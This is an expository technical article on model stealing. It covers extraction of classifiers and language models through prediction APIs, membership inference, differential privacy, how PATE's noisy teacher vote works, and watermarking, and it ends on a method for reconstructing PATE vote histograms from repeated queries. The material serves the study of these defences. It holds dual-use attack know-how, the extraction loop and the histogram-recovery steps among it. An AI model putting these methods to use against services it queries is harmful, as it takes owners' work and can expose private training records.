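# Private Aggregation of Teacher Models and Model Watermarking as Defences Against Model Stealing

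## Copying a model through its query interface

Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) and model watermarking often appear together in lists of defences against model stealing. Model stealing, or model extraction, means training a copy of a model from its answers to queries. PATE labels data by a noisy vote of many models, each trained on a separate slice of a private dataset. A watermark is a secret, checkable property that an owner plants in a model or its answers, hoping it will later show where a copy came from.

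Many companies keep their models on their own servers and charge customers a small fee for each prediction. A customer sends an input through an application programming interface (API) and gets a prediction back, but never sees the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Each input and its prediction form a labelled example, however, and a customer can use such examples to train a copy. A copier therefore avoids much of what the owner spent on the model. In the lecture slides *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan lists the owner's expenses as data, labelling, expertise and computing resources, and defines model stealing as deriving a model from someone else's without their consent.

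### The extraction loop

Suppose a company sells access to an image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. A copier gathers 10,000 unlabelled photographs from a public collection, a web search or an image generator, uploads them to the service as any customer might, and records the class returned for each. The copier then trains a neural network in the usual way, often starting with one that has some earlier training on public images, until its answers agree with the recorded classes. The model that supplied the answers is the original model and the newly trained one is the copy, though papers often call them the "victim" and the "surrogate".

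A careful copier queries the model in more than one round. After the first round, the partly trained copy classifies some photographs with high confidence and others with low confidence, and the copier can use the next round to query the model on the low-confidence cases. Researchers call this active learning.

Distillation is the general term for training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Extraction follows the same steps as legitimate distillation but without the model owner's permission.

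The loop also works for language models. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six versions of it to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the written replies of a 70-billion-parameter model. Their standard limit was 1,000 queries. Real copiers can spread their queries over many accounts, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) calls the "multi-account distillation threat". Developers of large models faced this practice in 2026.

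### The attacks of 2016

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave the first formal account of the problem in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, and copied them through the query interface. Copying a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a decision tree for credit data on BigML took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input they tried.

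So few queries sufficed because the services returned a precise confidence score with each answer. For simple models that is enough to solve for the parameters directly. A logistic regression, which chooses between two classes from d input features, computes its confidence p as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where x is the input, w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. Anyone who knows x and p can rearrange this into w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p)), a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. Ask d + 1 suitably different questions and the whole model falls out by algebra. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for models of this kind, or less than ten cents' worth at Google's prices.

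A service can stop returning the scores, but the same researchers found that copying then took up to 100 times as many queries. For small neural networks, around 108,200 queries per model gave copies that agreed with the original on 99.16% of test inputs. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, that many would cost about $54, and querying the 10,000 photographs in the running example would cost $5. Prices differ between services and have changed since, but the query fee was never much of a barrier for models of this size.

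### What 10,000 answers buy

A hard label is an answer that gives only the top class ("ship"). A soft label gives the full set of scores, say 0.81 for ship, 0.15 for aeroplane and small amounts for the other eight classes. Soft labels carry more information about how the original model separates the classes, and copies trained on them were better than copies trained on hard labels in every earlier comparison reviewed in *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025).

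A copy can be judged by its task accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, or by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original model, right or wrong. This distinction comes from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which ties it to the attacker's motive. A thief who wants a free classifier cares about accuracy, while someone on reconnaissance, who plans to use the copy to find inputs that will fool the original, needs a copy that reproduces the original's answers, including its mistakes.

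Oliynyk and colleagues measured both in an experiment very close to the running example. Their original model sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10, a public research collection, into ten classes. It was right on 93.61% of test images and returned only hard labels. Each copy below used 10,000 queries and started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection.

| Images the copier sends | Task accuracy | Fidelity |
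|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the original model's own data | 92.01% | 91.01% |
| CINIC-10, similar but harder photographs | 84.83% | 84.69% |
| Artificial images from a generator | 73.72% | 73.40% |
| Artificial images, picked by active learning | 78.51% | 78.55% |

The attack's success clearly depends on whether the query images are in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the data the model was built for. CIFAR-10 photographs are in-distribution by construction, and CINIC-10 photographs are nearly so. For out-of-distribution photographs, which come from outside the domain altogether, Oliynyk and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, also with 10,000 queries, that reached a fidelity of 64.23% with hard labels and 77.29% with soft labels. The set-ups differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable with those in the table. Still, a copier with only hard labels and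 no access to the owner's data gets a usable classifier, though not a very good one.

A larger copy of the same classifier, trained with 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, reached a task accuracy of 96.67%, three points better than the original, probably because of the copy's ImageNet training. Its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agreed with the original, was only 93.50%. The two agreed on 98.44% of the inputs the original classified correctly, but on only 21.13% of those it got wrong. Copies reproduce a model's correct answers far more readily than its errors, which is a problem for watermarking because many watermarks are deliberate errors.

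Few thieves need a perfect replica, which is much harder to get than an approximate one. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, for some small networks, a copier who sees only inputs and outputs needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width. With ordinary 8-bit pixels as inputs, copying one of these hard-to-copy networks only 12 units wide takes roughly four billion queries.

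### Stealing the data is a different theft

The same interface can also leak information about the records on which the owner trained the model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes membership inference attacks, in which the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the data. If the records are medical scans, these attacks harm patients as well as the company.

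Copying a model can help an attacker recover its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. They then ran an inversion attack on the copy, without further queries to the original, and recovered recognisable images of all 40. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. But either attack can be done alone. The attackers in the table who used artificial images copied models without obtaining any training records, and an attacker can test whether a patient's scan was in the training data without copying the model.

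Differential privacy is a guarantee against the theft of records. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training method that adds noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output. The number ε limits the factor by which that probability can grow. At ε = 0.1 an output can become at most about 10.5% more likely, while at ε = 3 it can become about twenty times as likely. The number δ is a small extra allowance on top of that limit. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that published a few people's records in full could satisfy the definition.

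*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives another way to read the pair (ε, δ), as a limit on how well an observer who sees the output can guess whether one particular record was in the data. If the observer accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, then with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ they must miss the record at least 94.5% of the time when it is there. With ε = 3, the guaranteed miss rate drops to about 5%, which is almost no protection.

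The privacy budget is the total privacy loss an owner will allow. If the owner adds noise only during training, the model's later answers cause no further privacy loss. If the system consults the private data for each answer, every query uses part of the budget, and in the simplest accounting the ε and δ of the answers add up.

Differential privacy concerns individual training records, not the model's behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that "quantifies privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset". The visual features that distinguish ships appear in thousands of photographs, so a classifier can learn them without any one photograph. A differentially private classifier can therefore still learn the general patterns that a copier wants, and the copier can obtain them by querying it.

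Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2016 that one should not expect differential privacy to prevent extraction, because it "is not defined to do so". Their example was a training method that discards the data and sets every parameter of a logistic regression to zero. The method is perfectly private, since no record influences the result, but a copier can still recover every parameter with the algebra above. They suggested that one might instead apply differential privacy to the parameters, so that answers would not let a copier tell neighbouring models apart, but left open how that would work.

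### When each defence acts

Defences against copying can be roughly ordered by when they apply. Some, such as differentially private training and PATE, apply before any copying starts, while the owner is still building the model. PATE uses a noisy vote to limit what any single training record can contribute to the labels.

The owner can also defend the model while the copier is sending queries, by watching for suspicious patterns, slowing customers down, or altering the answers so that they make poor training data. Each option has a drawback. An honest customer would also send photographs of ships and frogs, so a monitor that flags such images will flag paying clients too. Altering a hard label gives the customer a wrong answer. Oliynyk and colleagues tried two defences that changed about 1% of the labels, and in most cases the copies lost no more than a percentage point of performance. Asokan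 judges the existing methods of prevention and detection "not effective" and turns to deterrence by proving ownership afterwards.

Watermarking helps to identify a stolen model after the theft, although the owner has to prepare it in advance. The owner adds the mark to the model during training, or to the answers as the service returns them, and looks for it once a suspect model has appeared, when the copy already exists. Oliynyk and colleagues write that such methods "can only serve as evidence". *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) notes that the owner also needs at least partial access to the stolen model. The owner may therefore never be able to test a copy that is used privately.

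### How the two came to share a list

Huawei's 2018 *AI Security White Paper* shows how PATE and model watermarking come to be paired. It lists three defences against "model/data stealing": PATE, differentially private training and model watermarking. However, it gives them different purposes. PATE works by "ensuring the privacy of the training data". The entry on differential privacy cites a method of adding noise during training "to protect the privacy of model data", which could refer to the model or its training data, though the cited method protects training records. Only watermarking is meant to address copying, by helping to "check whether some other model was obtained by stealing the original model".

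The slash in "model/data" joins two problems that Huawei separates earlier in the same document. There, "model confidentiality" concerns an attacker who builds a clone through queries, and "data privacy" concerns one who queries a model to obtain users' private information. The section on attacks merges them into a single "model or training data extraction attack", yet the harms it lists are the loss of intellectual property and the use of copied models to craft deceptive inputs. Neither is a leak of training records, which is the harm that PATE addresses. A reader who goes straight to the list of defences could reasonably conclude that PATE makes a classifier harder to copy, but nothing in the entry supports that.

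Like the white paper, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still lists differential privacy alongside watermarking as a defence against extraction. Asokan instead treats differential privacy as the defence against the reconstruction of training data, and watermarking as a way to settle who owns a model.

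## How private aggregation of teacher models works

Private Aggregation of Teacher Models (PATE) lets an owner use private records to train a classifier without releasing any model trained directly on them. The owner keeps the teacher models secret and deploys only a separate model, trained on labels that the teachers choose by vote. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method.

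### From private records to a public student

Suppose a hospital holds 50,000 scans, each labelled with one of ten diagnoses, and wants to offer a classifier without exposing any patient's scan. With PATE it would take these steps:

1. Split the scans into 250 parts of 200 scans each, with no scan in more than one part.
2. Train one model, called a teacher, on each part. Any training method will do.
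3. Take an unlabelled scan from a public collection, show it to all 250 teachers, and count the votes for each diagnosis. These ten counts are the vote histogram.
4. Add random noise to each count.
5. Release the diagnosis with the highest noisy count, and nothing else.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a limited number of public scans, then train a new model, the student, on those scans and their labels.

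If the hospital let customers query the teachers directly, every answer would use up part of the privacy budget, and the service would eventually have to stop. Each teacher was also trained on raw scans without privacy protection and may have memorised some of them. The student is trained only on public scans and noisy labels, so its privacy loss stops growing when the labelling ends, and customers can then query it without limit. Even someone who obtains the student's parameters learns no more about the patients than the labels revealed.

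The method needs public inputs that resemble the private ones. Papernot and colleagues considered this a mild requirement because public collections of text, images and medical data exist. It would be harder to meet for unusual kinds of records.

Each label from the teachers can reveal a little about their private training data, so the student should need as few labels as possible. The 2016 experiments used semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled inputs as well as labelled ones. One student trained on 9,000 images of handwritten digits, and the teachers labelled only 100 of them.

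### Why one record moves at most one vote

Removing one patient's scan from the hospital's data and retraining all the teachers leaves 249 of them exactly as before, because the scan was in only one part of the data. The remaining teacher may change in any way, and the privacy analysis covers the worst case. But that teacher has only one vote, so at most one count in the histogram falls by one and another rises by one.

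The guarantee depends on the parts being disjoint. If the same scan went to 20 teachers, it could move 20 votes, and the noise would have to be about 20 times as large to hide it. The same problem arises when a patient has several scans and they go to different teachers. For text data, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, requires that all of a person's data stay in one part to protect the whole person.

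Without noise, a single vote could still decide a close result. If 125 teachers chose one diagnosis and 124 another, moving one vote would change the released label, and an observer who knew every record but one could learn something about that record. Noise makes either label a plausible result whether or not the vote moves.

### The Laplace version

The 2016 method releases the label

f(x) = argmax_j { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }

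where n_j(x) is the number of teachers that chose class j for input x, argmax picks the class with the largest total, and Lap(1/γ) is a fresh random number for each class. These numbers come from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero, and their average size is 1/γ. A smaller γ therefore means more noise and more privacy. (One sentence in the 2016 paper has this the wrong way round, though its analysis is correct.)

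Each answer satisfies (2γ, 0)-differential privacy, with the factor of two because one record can change two vote counts. The experiments used γ = 0.05, which adds noise of about 20 votes and gives each answer an ε of 0.1.

The cost of T such answers together is

ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ))

The bound on privacy loss, ε, is 5.80 for 100 answers at δ = 10⁻⁵. For 1,000 answers at δ = 10⁻⁶ it is about 26, which gives no real protection. Papernot and colleagues reduced these bounds to 2.04 and 8.19 with an analysis that counts less privacy loss for an answer when the teachers agree.

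Using more teachers gives the winning class a larger lead in votes, so the owner can add more noise without changing the winner, but it leaves each teacher with less data. With 250 teachers, the average teacher was right on 83.86% of test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 83.18% from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The noisy vote was right on 93.18% and 87.79%. A single model trained on all the private data reached 99.18% and 92.8%.

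### Gaussian noise and the full price of an answer

In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Gaussian noise produces very large values much less often, so a losing class is less likely to overtake the winner. By the bounds in the two papers, a class that trails by eight times the noise parameter (1/γ for Laplace, σ for Gaussian) has a probability of overtaking the winner of at most about 0.0008 under Laplace noise and 0.000000008 under Gaussian noise. The difference matters most when there are many classes, because each losing class is another chance for an error.

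The 2018 analysis measures privacy loss using Rényi differential privacy. This version of differential privacy limits a kind of average of the changes in the outputs' probabilities, rather than the change in every output's probability. A number λ, called the order, sets how much weight the average gives to extreme cases. The advantage of this version is that the privacy losses from successive answers simply add up.

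Gaussian noise on one count that shifts by one vote costs λ/(2σ²). One record can shift two counts, so an answer costs λ/σ². After T answers the total is cλ, where c = T/σ². To convert this into the usual pair (ε, δ), write L for ln(1/δ). Then, for any λ above 1,

ε = cλ + L/(λ − 1)

The owner may choose whichever λ gives the smallest result. That is λ = 1 + √(L/c), and substituting it gives

ε = c + 2√(cL)

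With σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, L is about 11.5. For 1,000 answers, c is 0.625 and ε is about 6, which allows one record to make an outcome about 400 times as likely. For 10,000 answers ε is about 23, and for 100,000 it is about 116. The owner could lower ε by raising σ, but with only 250 votes to count, there is little room for more noise.

The formula gives an ε of similar size to those in the 2018 paper. For one experiment there, which answered 10,762 queries with σ = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives about 10. Papernot and colleagues applied a standard composition theorem to two experiments on the same data and got 8.42 and 10.14 before any discount for agreement. Their theorem is different, so the values need not match exactly.

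### Why agreement makes an answer cheaper

The full price assumes the worst possible vote. Most real votes are far from that, and the 2018 analysis measures how far by the probability that noise produces the wrong winner. That probability is at most

½ Σ erfc((n_top − n_i) / 2σ)

where n_top is the count of the leading class, n_i is the count of another class, and the sum runs over all the other classes. The function erfc, the complementary error function, gives the area in the tails of a bell curve. Each term is the chance that one particular loser overtakes the leader.

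If all 250 teachers choose the same diagnosis and σ = 40, each of the nine other classes trails by 250 votes, so each term is ½ erfc(3.125), or about five in a million. The nine terms sum to about 0.000045.

Now suppose the teachers are divided, and the histogram is [4, 7, 117, 99, 4, 4, 0, 10, 4, 1]. The runner-up trails by 18 votes and overtakes the leader with probability 0.375. The other eight classes add about 0.19, which brings the bound to 0.56, so the released label may well be wrong.

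If one teacher in the unanimous group switches its vote, the bound on the probability that a wrong class wins rises from 0.000045 to 0.000049. The released label is almost certain to be the same with or without the record, so it reveals almost nothing about the record. The chance that the newly chosen class overtakes the winner rises noticeably, from about 4.9 to 5.8 in a million, but such a rare event adds little to the average privacy loss. In the divided group, a switch from the leader to the runner-up raises the runner-up's chance of overtaking from 37.5% to 38.9%. Both labels are common results there, and either one gives an observer a little evidence about the record.

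Papernot and colleagues proved a theorem that uses the bound to calculate the privacy loss from an answer. When the bound is close to zero, so is the privacy loss. If 1,000 answers were all unanimous, the theorem would give a total ε of about 0.55 instead of 6. The theorem does not apply to the divided vote, because 0.56 is outside the range in which it holds, so the privacy loss for that answer is the full λ/σ².

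The reduced ε depends on the teachers' votes, which depend on the private records, so it is itself private information. An owner who wants to publish it must first add noise. The figures reported for the 2016 experiments did not include this noise, whose scale would have been below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN. In the 2018 work, the correction increased the original estimate by less than half. An owner also cannot calculate the reduced ε until the teachers have voted, whereas the formula without the reduction gives a figure in advance.

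### Answering only when the teachers agree

Divided votes cost the most and are the most likely to give the student a wrong label, so the obvious step is not to answer them. The 2018 paper calls its rule for this Confident-GNMax. It works in two stages, with a threshold T (no longer the number of answers) and two noise levels:

- Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest count. If the result is below T, give no answer.
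- Otherwise, add fresh noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every count and release the winner as before.

The check has to be noisy because a refusal also reveals something about the votes. It adds to the privacy loss of every query, answered or not, so the owner sets σ₁ well above σ₂ to keep that loss small. For MNIST the settings were T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40. With these settings, the worst-case privacy loss from a check is about one twenty-eighth of that from an answer. The large noise also makes the check fairly crude, so the unanimous vote above would pass about 63% of the time and the divided vote about 29%.

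Another version, Interactive-GNMax, compares the teachers' votes with the student's own predictions. The teachers label an example only if their votes differ clearly from the student's prediction. If the check finds no clear difference and the student is confident, the student's prediction is used as the label, and only the check uses any of the privacy budget. In these experiments the checks used between a third and a half of the budget.

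The table below shows the published results for three image collections. Glyph is a set of characters from computer fonts, with 150 classes. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the private data without privacy protection.

| Data | Version | Queries answered | ε | Student accuracy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
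| MNIST | Confident | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive, two rounds | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

The MNIST and SVHN rows use 250 teachers and the Glyph rows 5,000. The value of δ is 10⁻⁵ for MNIST, 10⁻⁶ for SVHN and 10⁻⁸ for Glyph. For the Glyph students, the text of the 2018 paper differs from its results table, giving 73.5% accuracy at an ε of 1.02 for the Confident version and 10,422 answered queries for the Interactive one. The figures above follow the table.

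These are old results on small images, but they show how much the discount and the refusals helped. On SVHN, the Confident version answered six times as many queries as the smaller Laplace run for about the same ε, and the student's accuracy rose by nearly nine points. The noisy vote itself was 93.18% accurate on MNIST and 87.79% on SVHN. Except for the SVHN student trained on 500 answers, the MNIST and SVHN students trained on 1,000 or fewer Laplace answers were more accurate than the vote. They could exceed it because they also learned from unlabelled images.

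Glyph was the harder test, with some classes five times as common as others and at least 10% of the labels wrong. The best student's accuracy was almost seven percentage points below that of the model trained without privacy, even though the teachers had 65 million images between them. Papernot and colleagues suspected that the uneven classes caused the gap, since a student needs many more queries to collect enough labels for the rare ones. Teachers also tend to disagree on unusual inputs, so labelling these uses more of the privacy budget. PATE therefore works best on common, clear cases, and an owner whose customers care about rare ones should expect to lose some accuracy.

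### Versions for text

Under PATE, the teachers vote once per query for a classifier, but a language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needs a separate vote, which adds to the privacy loss. The teachers also choose from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens instead of ten classes.

Several early methods kept the trained teachers. According to *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024), SeqPATE shortens the list of candidate words before the vote and uses distillation to query the teachers less often. SubMix and PMixED fine-tune language models on disjoint parts of the private text and blend their predictions with those of a public model. This approach needs more than 30 models in memory at once and enough private text to train each of them.

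Many newer methods require no training. They give one existing language model many prompts, each containing a different set of private examples, and each prompt acts as a teacher. PromptPATE, for instance, uses the prompted teachers to label public examples, then puts those examples into a "student prompt" that the owner can use freely. *How to DP-fy Your Data* cites an ε of 0.147 for PromptPATE, a figure that includes the discount for agreement.

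Teachers are less likely to agree on text because a sentence can often continue in several good ways. If ten next words are equally suitable, 250 teachers will give each about 25 votes, and noise with σ = 40 will obscure these counts. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) solved this by drawing one random number u_j for each word j in the vocabulary and sharing it with every teacher. Each teacher then votes for the word with the largest value of p_j/u_j, where p_j is the probability that the teacher gives to the word. Teachers with the same probabilities always choose the same word, yet over many draws they choose each word in proportion to its probability. A change in one teacher's data still changes only one vote, so the privacy analysis still applies.

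Cohen and colleagues tested this on the open model Llama-3.1-8B with 512 prompts, each containing ten instructions from a dataset that stood in for private data. When the teachers chose independently, no suitable word for continuing one half-written instruction could get more than about 17% of the votes. With shared random numbers, words still passed when the system required half the votes. The experiment used these vote thresholds as a proxy for privacy loss and did not calculate a total ε for complete texts.

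Other methods save privacy budget in a similar way. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) groups private examples by topic so that the predictions within a group are more alike. It then takes a private median of the predictions instead of an average, because one record moves a median very little when the predictions are close together. Some systems first check whether a public model would have produced the same token, and use privacy budget on the private answer only if it would not.

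Long texts still use a lot of privacy budget. *How to DP-fy Your Data* estimates that prompting with about 1,000 private examples yields around 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each, at an ε of 10. The guide recommends the approach for quick prototypes and short texts. An owner with enough data and computing power will almost always get better text by fine-tuning a model with differential privacy, because generating tokens from that model uses no further privacy budget.

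Two papers from 2026 keep the vote but use a different privacy guarantee. PAC privacy assumes that the real dataset is secretly one of a known set of possible datasets, and limits how much an observer can improve on a prior guess about the real one. The amount of noise depends on how much the output varies between those datasets. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) trains a student on public inputs with the resulting noisy labels, much as PATE does, and keeps only labels that the noise is unlikely to have changed.

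In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) extended the idea to text. They trained 128 versions of GPT-2-small, a small language model from 2019, with each private record in exactly 64 of them. One version is secretly the real one, and the amount of noise added to its vote depends on how much all 128 disagree. If the vote is unanimous, no noise is needed. The system kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning on the private text. After a million tokens, an observer guessing whether a given record was in the real version's training data would be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

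This guarantee is weaker than PATE's because it holds for a random choice among those 128 datasets, not for every possible pair. The datasets also overlap, so one record can influence half of the teachers rather than just one, as in PATE. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a string in the private text and made the models memorise it, an observer could not tell whether the real version had been trained on the string, but the system still printed it.

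## What private aggregation does and does not hide from a copier

The owner of a PATE system can sell access to either the student or the ensemble of teachers, which takes a new vote on every customer's input. Only the ensemble uses up privacy budget as it answers, so a copier's position depends on which of the two it can query.

### Serving the student

*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) explains that PATE's designers intended the owner to deploy the student model, which protects the private records even from someone who sees its parameters. Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023) point out in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* that the owner can therefore make the student public.

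The privacy guarantee protects patients, but it does not stop anyone from copying the model. If the hospital posted the student's parameters on its website, anyone could download a perfect copy without sending a query, and the patients would be as well protected as before.

PATE also does not limit how many queries the student answers. All the randomness was in the training labels, so the finished student gives the same answer each time it receives the same query. It can also return confidence scores if the owner allows it. The extraction loop therefore works on the student as it does on any ordinary classifier.

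PATE may help the copier a little. It needs public inputs that resemble the private ones, and a copier can use the same inputs as queries. Such in-distribution queries produce the best copies. Ihrig's (2021) master's thesis, *Attacking Differentially Private CNNs Trained with PATE*, assumes that an attacker has the public collection. Ihrig argues that model inversion is therefore a minor threat to a PATE student, because someone who already has typical images and can get the student to label them has little reason to reconstruct any. Labelling typical images with the student is also the first half of an extraction attack.

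The student is usually less accurate than a model trained directly on the private data. A copy will tend to inherit this weakness, but paying customers get the weaker model too. The loss of accuracy can be severe when the private dataset is small. Ihrig split the CIFAR-10 training images among as few as ten teachers and found that the teachers were right at most about 52% of the time. A classifier built on those votes would probably be a poor product even if nobody copied it.

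### Serving the teachers

If customers query the ensemble, PATE limits how many answers a copier can get, as a side effect. Papernot and colleagues describe the ensemble as a differentially private interface because the owner knows the privacy loss of each prediction. Once the total loss reaches the privacy budget, the ensemble stops answering all customers, including the copier.

It is unclear how good a copy someone could train before the service closed. A search of one preprint archive found no experiment that ran an extraction attack on a PATE ensemble, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest result was *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, which uses the privacy cost of a query to decide how much work the customer must do for the answer.

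PATE trains an authorised student model by querying the teachers and fitting the student to their aggregated answers, which is the same procedure a copier would use. The student's accuracy in PATE's experiments is therefore a fair estimate of what a copier could achieve with the same answers.

Ihrig trained students at five budgets on three image collections: SVHN (house numbers), Letters (handwritten letters, 26 classes) and FashionMNIST (clothing, ten classes). Each ensemble had 250 teachers and labelled an image only when the noisy agreement check passed. The students learned only from these labelled images, without the semi-supervised training used in the original experiments, so they are close to what a copier with no special skill would get.

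| Budget (ε) | SVHN answers | SVHN accuracy | Letters answers | Letters accuracy | FashionMNIST answers | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 62.35% | 96 | 57.10% | 144 | 73.65% |
| 2 | 573 | 81.26% | 393 | 78.96% | 506 | 80.07% |
| 3 | 1,309 | 85.06% | 796 | 81.54% | 1,020 | 81.75% |
| 5 | 3,206 | 87.58% | 1,959 | 84.00% | 2,557 | 82.85% |
| 10 | 7,248 | 89.42% | 6,175 | 85.17% | 4,212 | 82.78% |
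| No privacy | – | 91.87% | – | 92.19% | – | 92.00% |

In the row for ε = 10, the public images ran out before SVHN and FashionMNIST had used the whole budget. The last row gives the accuracy of models trained directly on the private images.

A privacy budget large enough to train a good student also lets a copier train a good model. At ε = 5, a copier who collected every SVHN answer would have a model about four points less accurate than one trained on the private data. A more skilled copier could do better with semi-supervised training, which brought the SVHN student of Papernot and colleagues within about a point of an unprotected model at a similar budget. At ε = 1, the copier would get only 62.35% accuracy, but the owner's student would be just as inaccurate, and the 148 answers used to train it are all that the service could ever give across all its customers.

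The privacy budget has to cover all customers together, because a patient's privacy loss adds up no matter who asks the questions. If a hundred customers shared the 3,206 SVHN answers equally, each would get 32. That is far too few to train a usable copy, so the budget would stop a copier with one account. But the 99 honest customers would also be cut off after 32 answers each, and a copier who opened most of the hundred accounts would still collect most of the answers.

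The agreement check hurts honest customers more than copiers. In Ihrig's experiments, the ensemble gave no answer to about 65% of the SVHN queries and roughly half of the others. A copier can replace the unanswered images with different ones, but a doctor who needs a diagnosis for a particular scan cannot. The check also removes many of the doubtful labels, so a copier would receive fairly clean training data. The SVHN answers were right 94% to 95% of the time, although the average teacher was right on only 85.78% of test images.

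### What the vote does protect

PATE does much better at protecting the privacy of training data, which is what Papernot and colleagues designed it to do. Ihrig ran two membership inference attacks against PATE students and against models trained on the same records without privacy protection. The first attack classifies a record as part of the private data if the model's highest confidence score passes a threshold. The second trains a small neural network to recognise the pattern of scores a model gives its own training records.

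On SVHN, both attacks did worse against the PATE students than against the unprotected models at every budget from 1 to 10. On FashionMNIST, guesses about the PATE students' private data were close to chance. On Letters, the attacks failed even when the model had no protection, so those results don't show whether PATE helps.

These tests support PATE, but not strongly. The attacks were also fairly weak against the unprotected FashionMNIST models, so PATE had little room to reduce their success. On SVHN, the threshold attack improved slightly as the budget grew, as expected, but the neural network attack did best against students with the two smallest budgets. Ihrig suggests that these students overfitted because they had so few labels. The better reason to trust PATE is its proof, which limits what any attack, including future ones, can learn about one record.

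The proof does not cover facts about the dataset as a whole, some of which Ihrig also tested. In some runs, half of the images in one SVHN class had extra contrast, and in others none did. The attacker had to work out which kind of data the teachers had learned from, using only the student's outputs. Ihrig trained one group of models on altered images and another on unaltered ones, then chose the group whose confidence scores were closer to the student's. This gave the right answer for 19 of 20 students when the attacker could train on the private data, which a real attacker would not have. With public data it was right for 14 of 20, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

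The second result is weak, but the first confirms that general features of the private images reach the student through the vote. The student would not work without these features, which are also what a copier wants.

### Recovering the votes behind an answer

An ensemble that customers can query is supposed to release one label at a time and keep the vote histogram secret. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) showed that a customer can often reconstruct the histogram by sending the same input many times. The teachers vote the same way each time, but the ensemble adds new noise to the counts, so the winning label varies. How often each label wins depends on the counts, which lets the customer estimate them.

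One divided vote in the MNIST experiments was [4, 7, 117, 99, 4, 4, 0, 10, 4, 1]. With noise of σ = 40, the class with 117 votes wins about 60% of the time, the class with 99 votes wins about 36%, and the other eight classes share the remaining 4%. An attacker who has seen a few thousand answers to this query can estimate these percentages quite accurately and look for the vote counts that would produce them.

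The attack uses an exact formula for the probability q_k that class k wins:

q_k = ∫ φ_k(a) · ∏_{i≠k} Φ_i(a) da

Here φ_k(a) is the probability density of the noisy count for class k at the value a, and Φ_i(a) is the probability that the noisy count for class i is below a. Class k wins with a noisy count of a if every other class has a noisy count below a, and the integral adds up the probability of this over all values of a.

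The attacker starts by guessing zero votes for every class, calculates the win rates this implies, and compares them with the observed ones. The attacker then uses gradient descent to adjust the guessed counts step by step until the two sets of rates nearly match. The win rates depend only on the differences between counts, so adding five votes to every class would not change them. The attacker therefore shifts all the final counts by the same amount so that they add up to the number of teachers. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows this number and the size of the noise.

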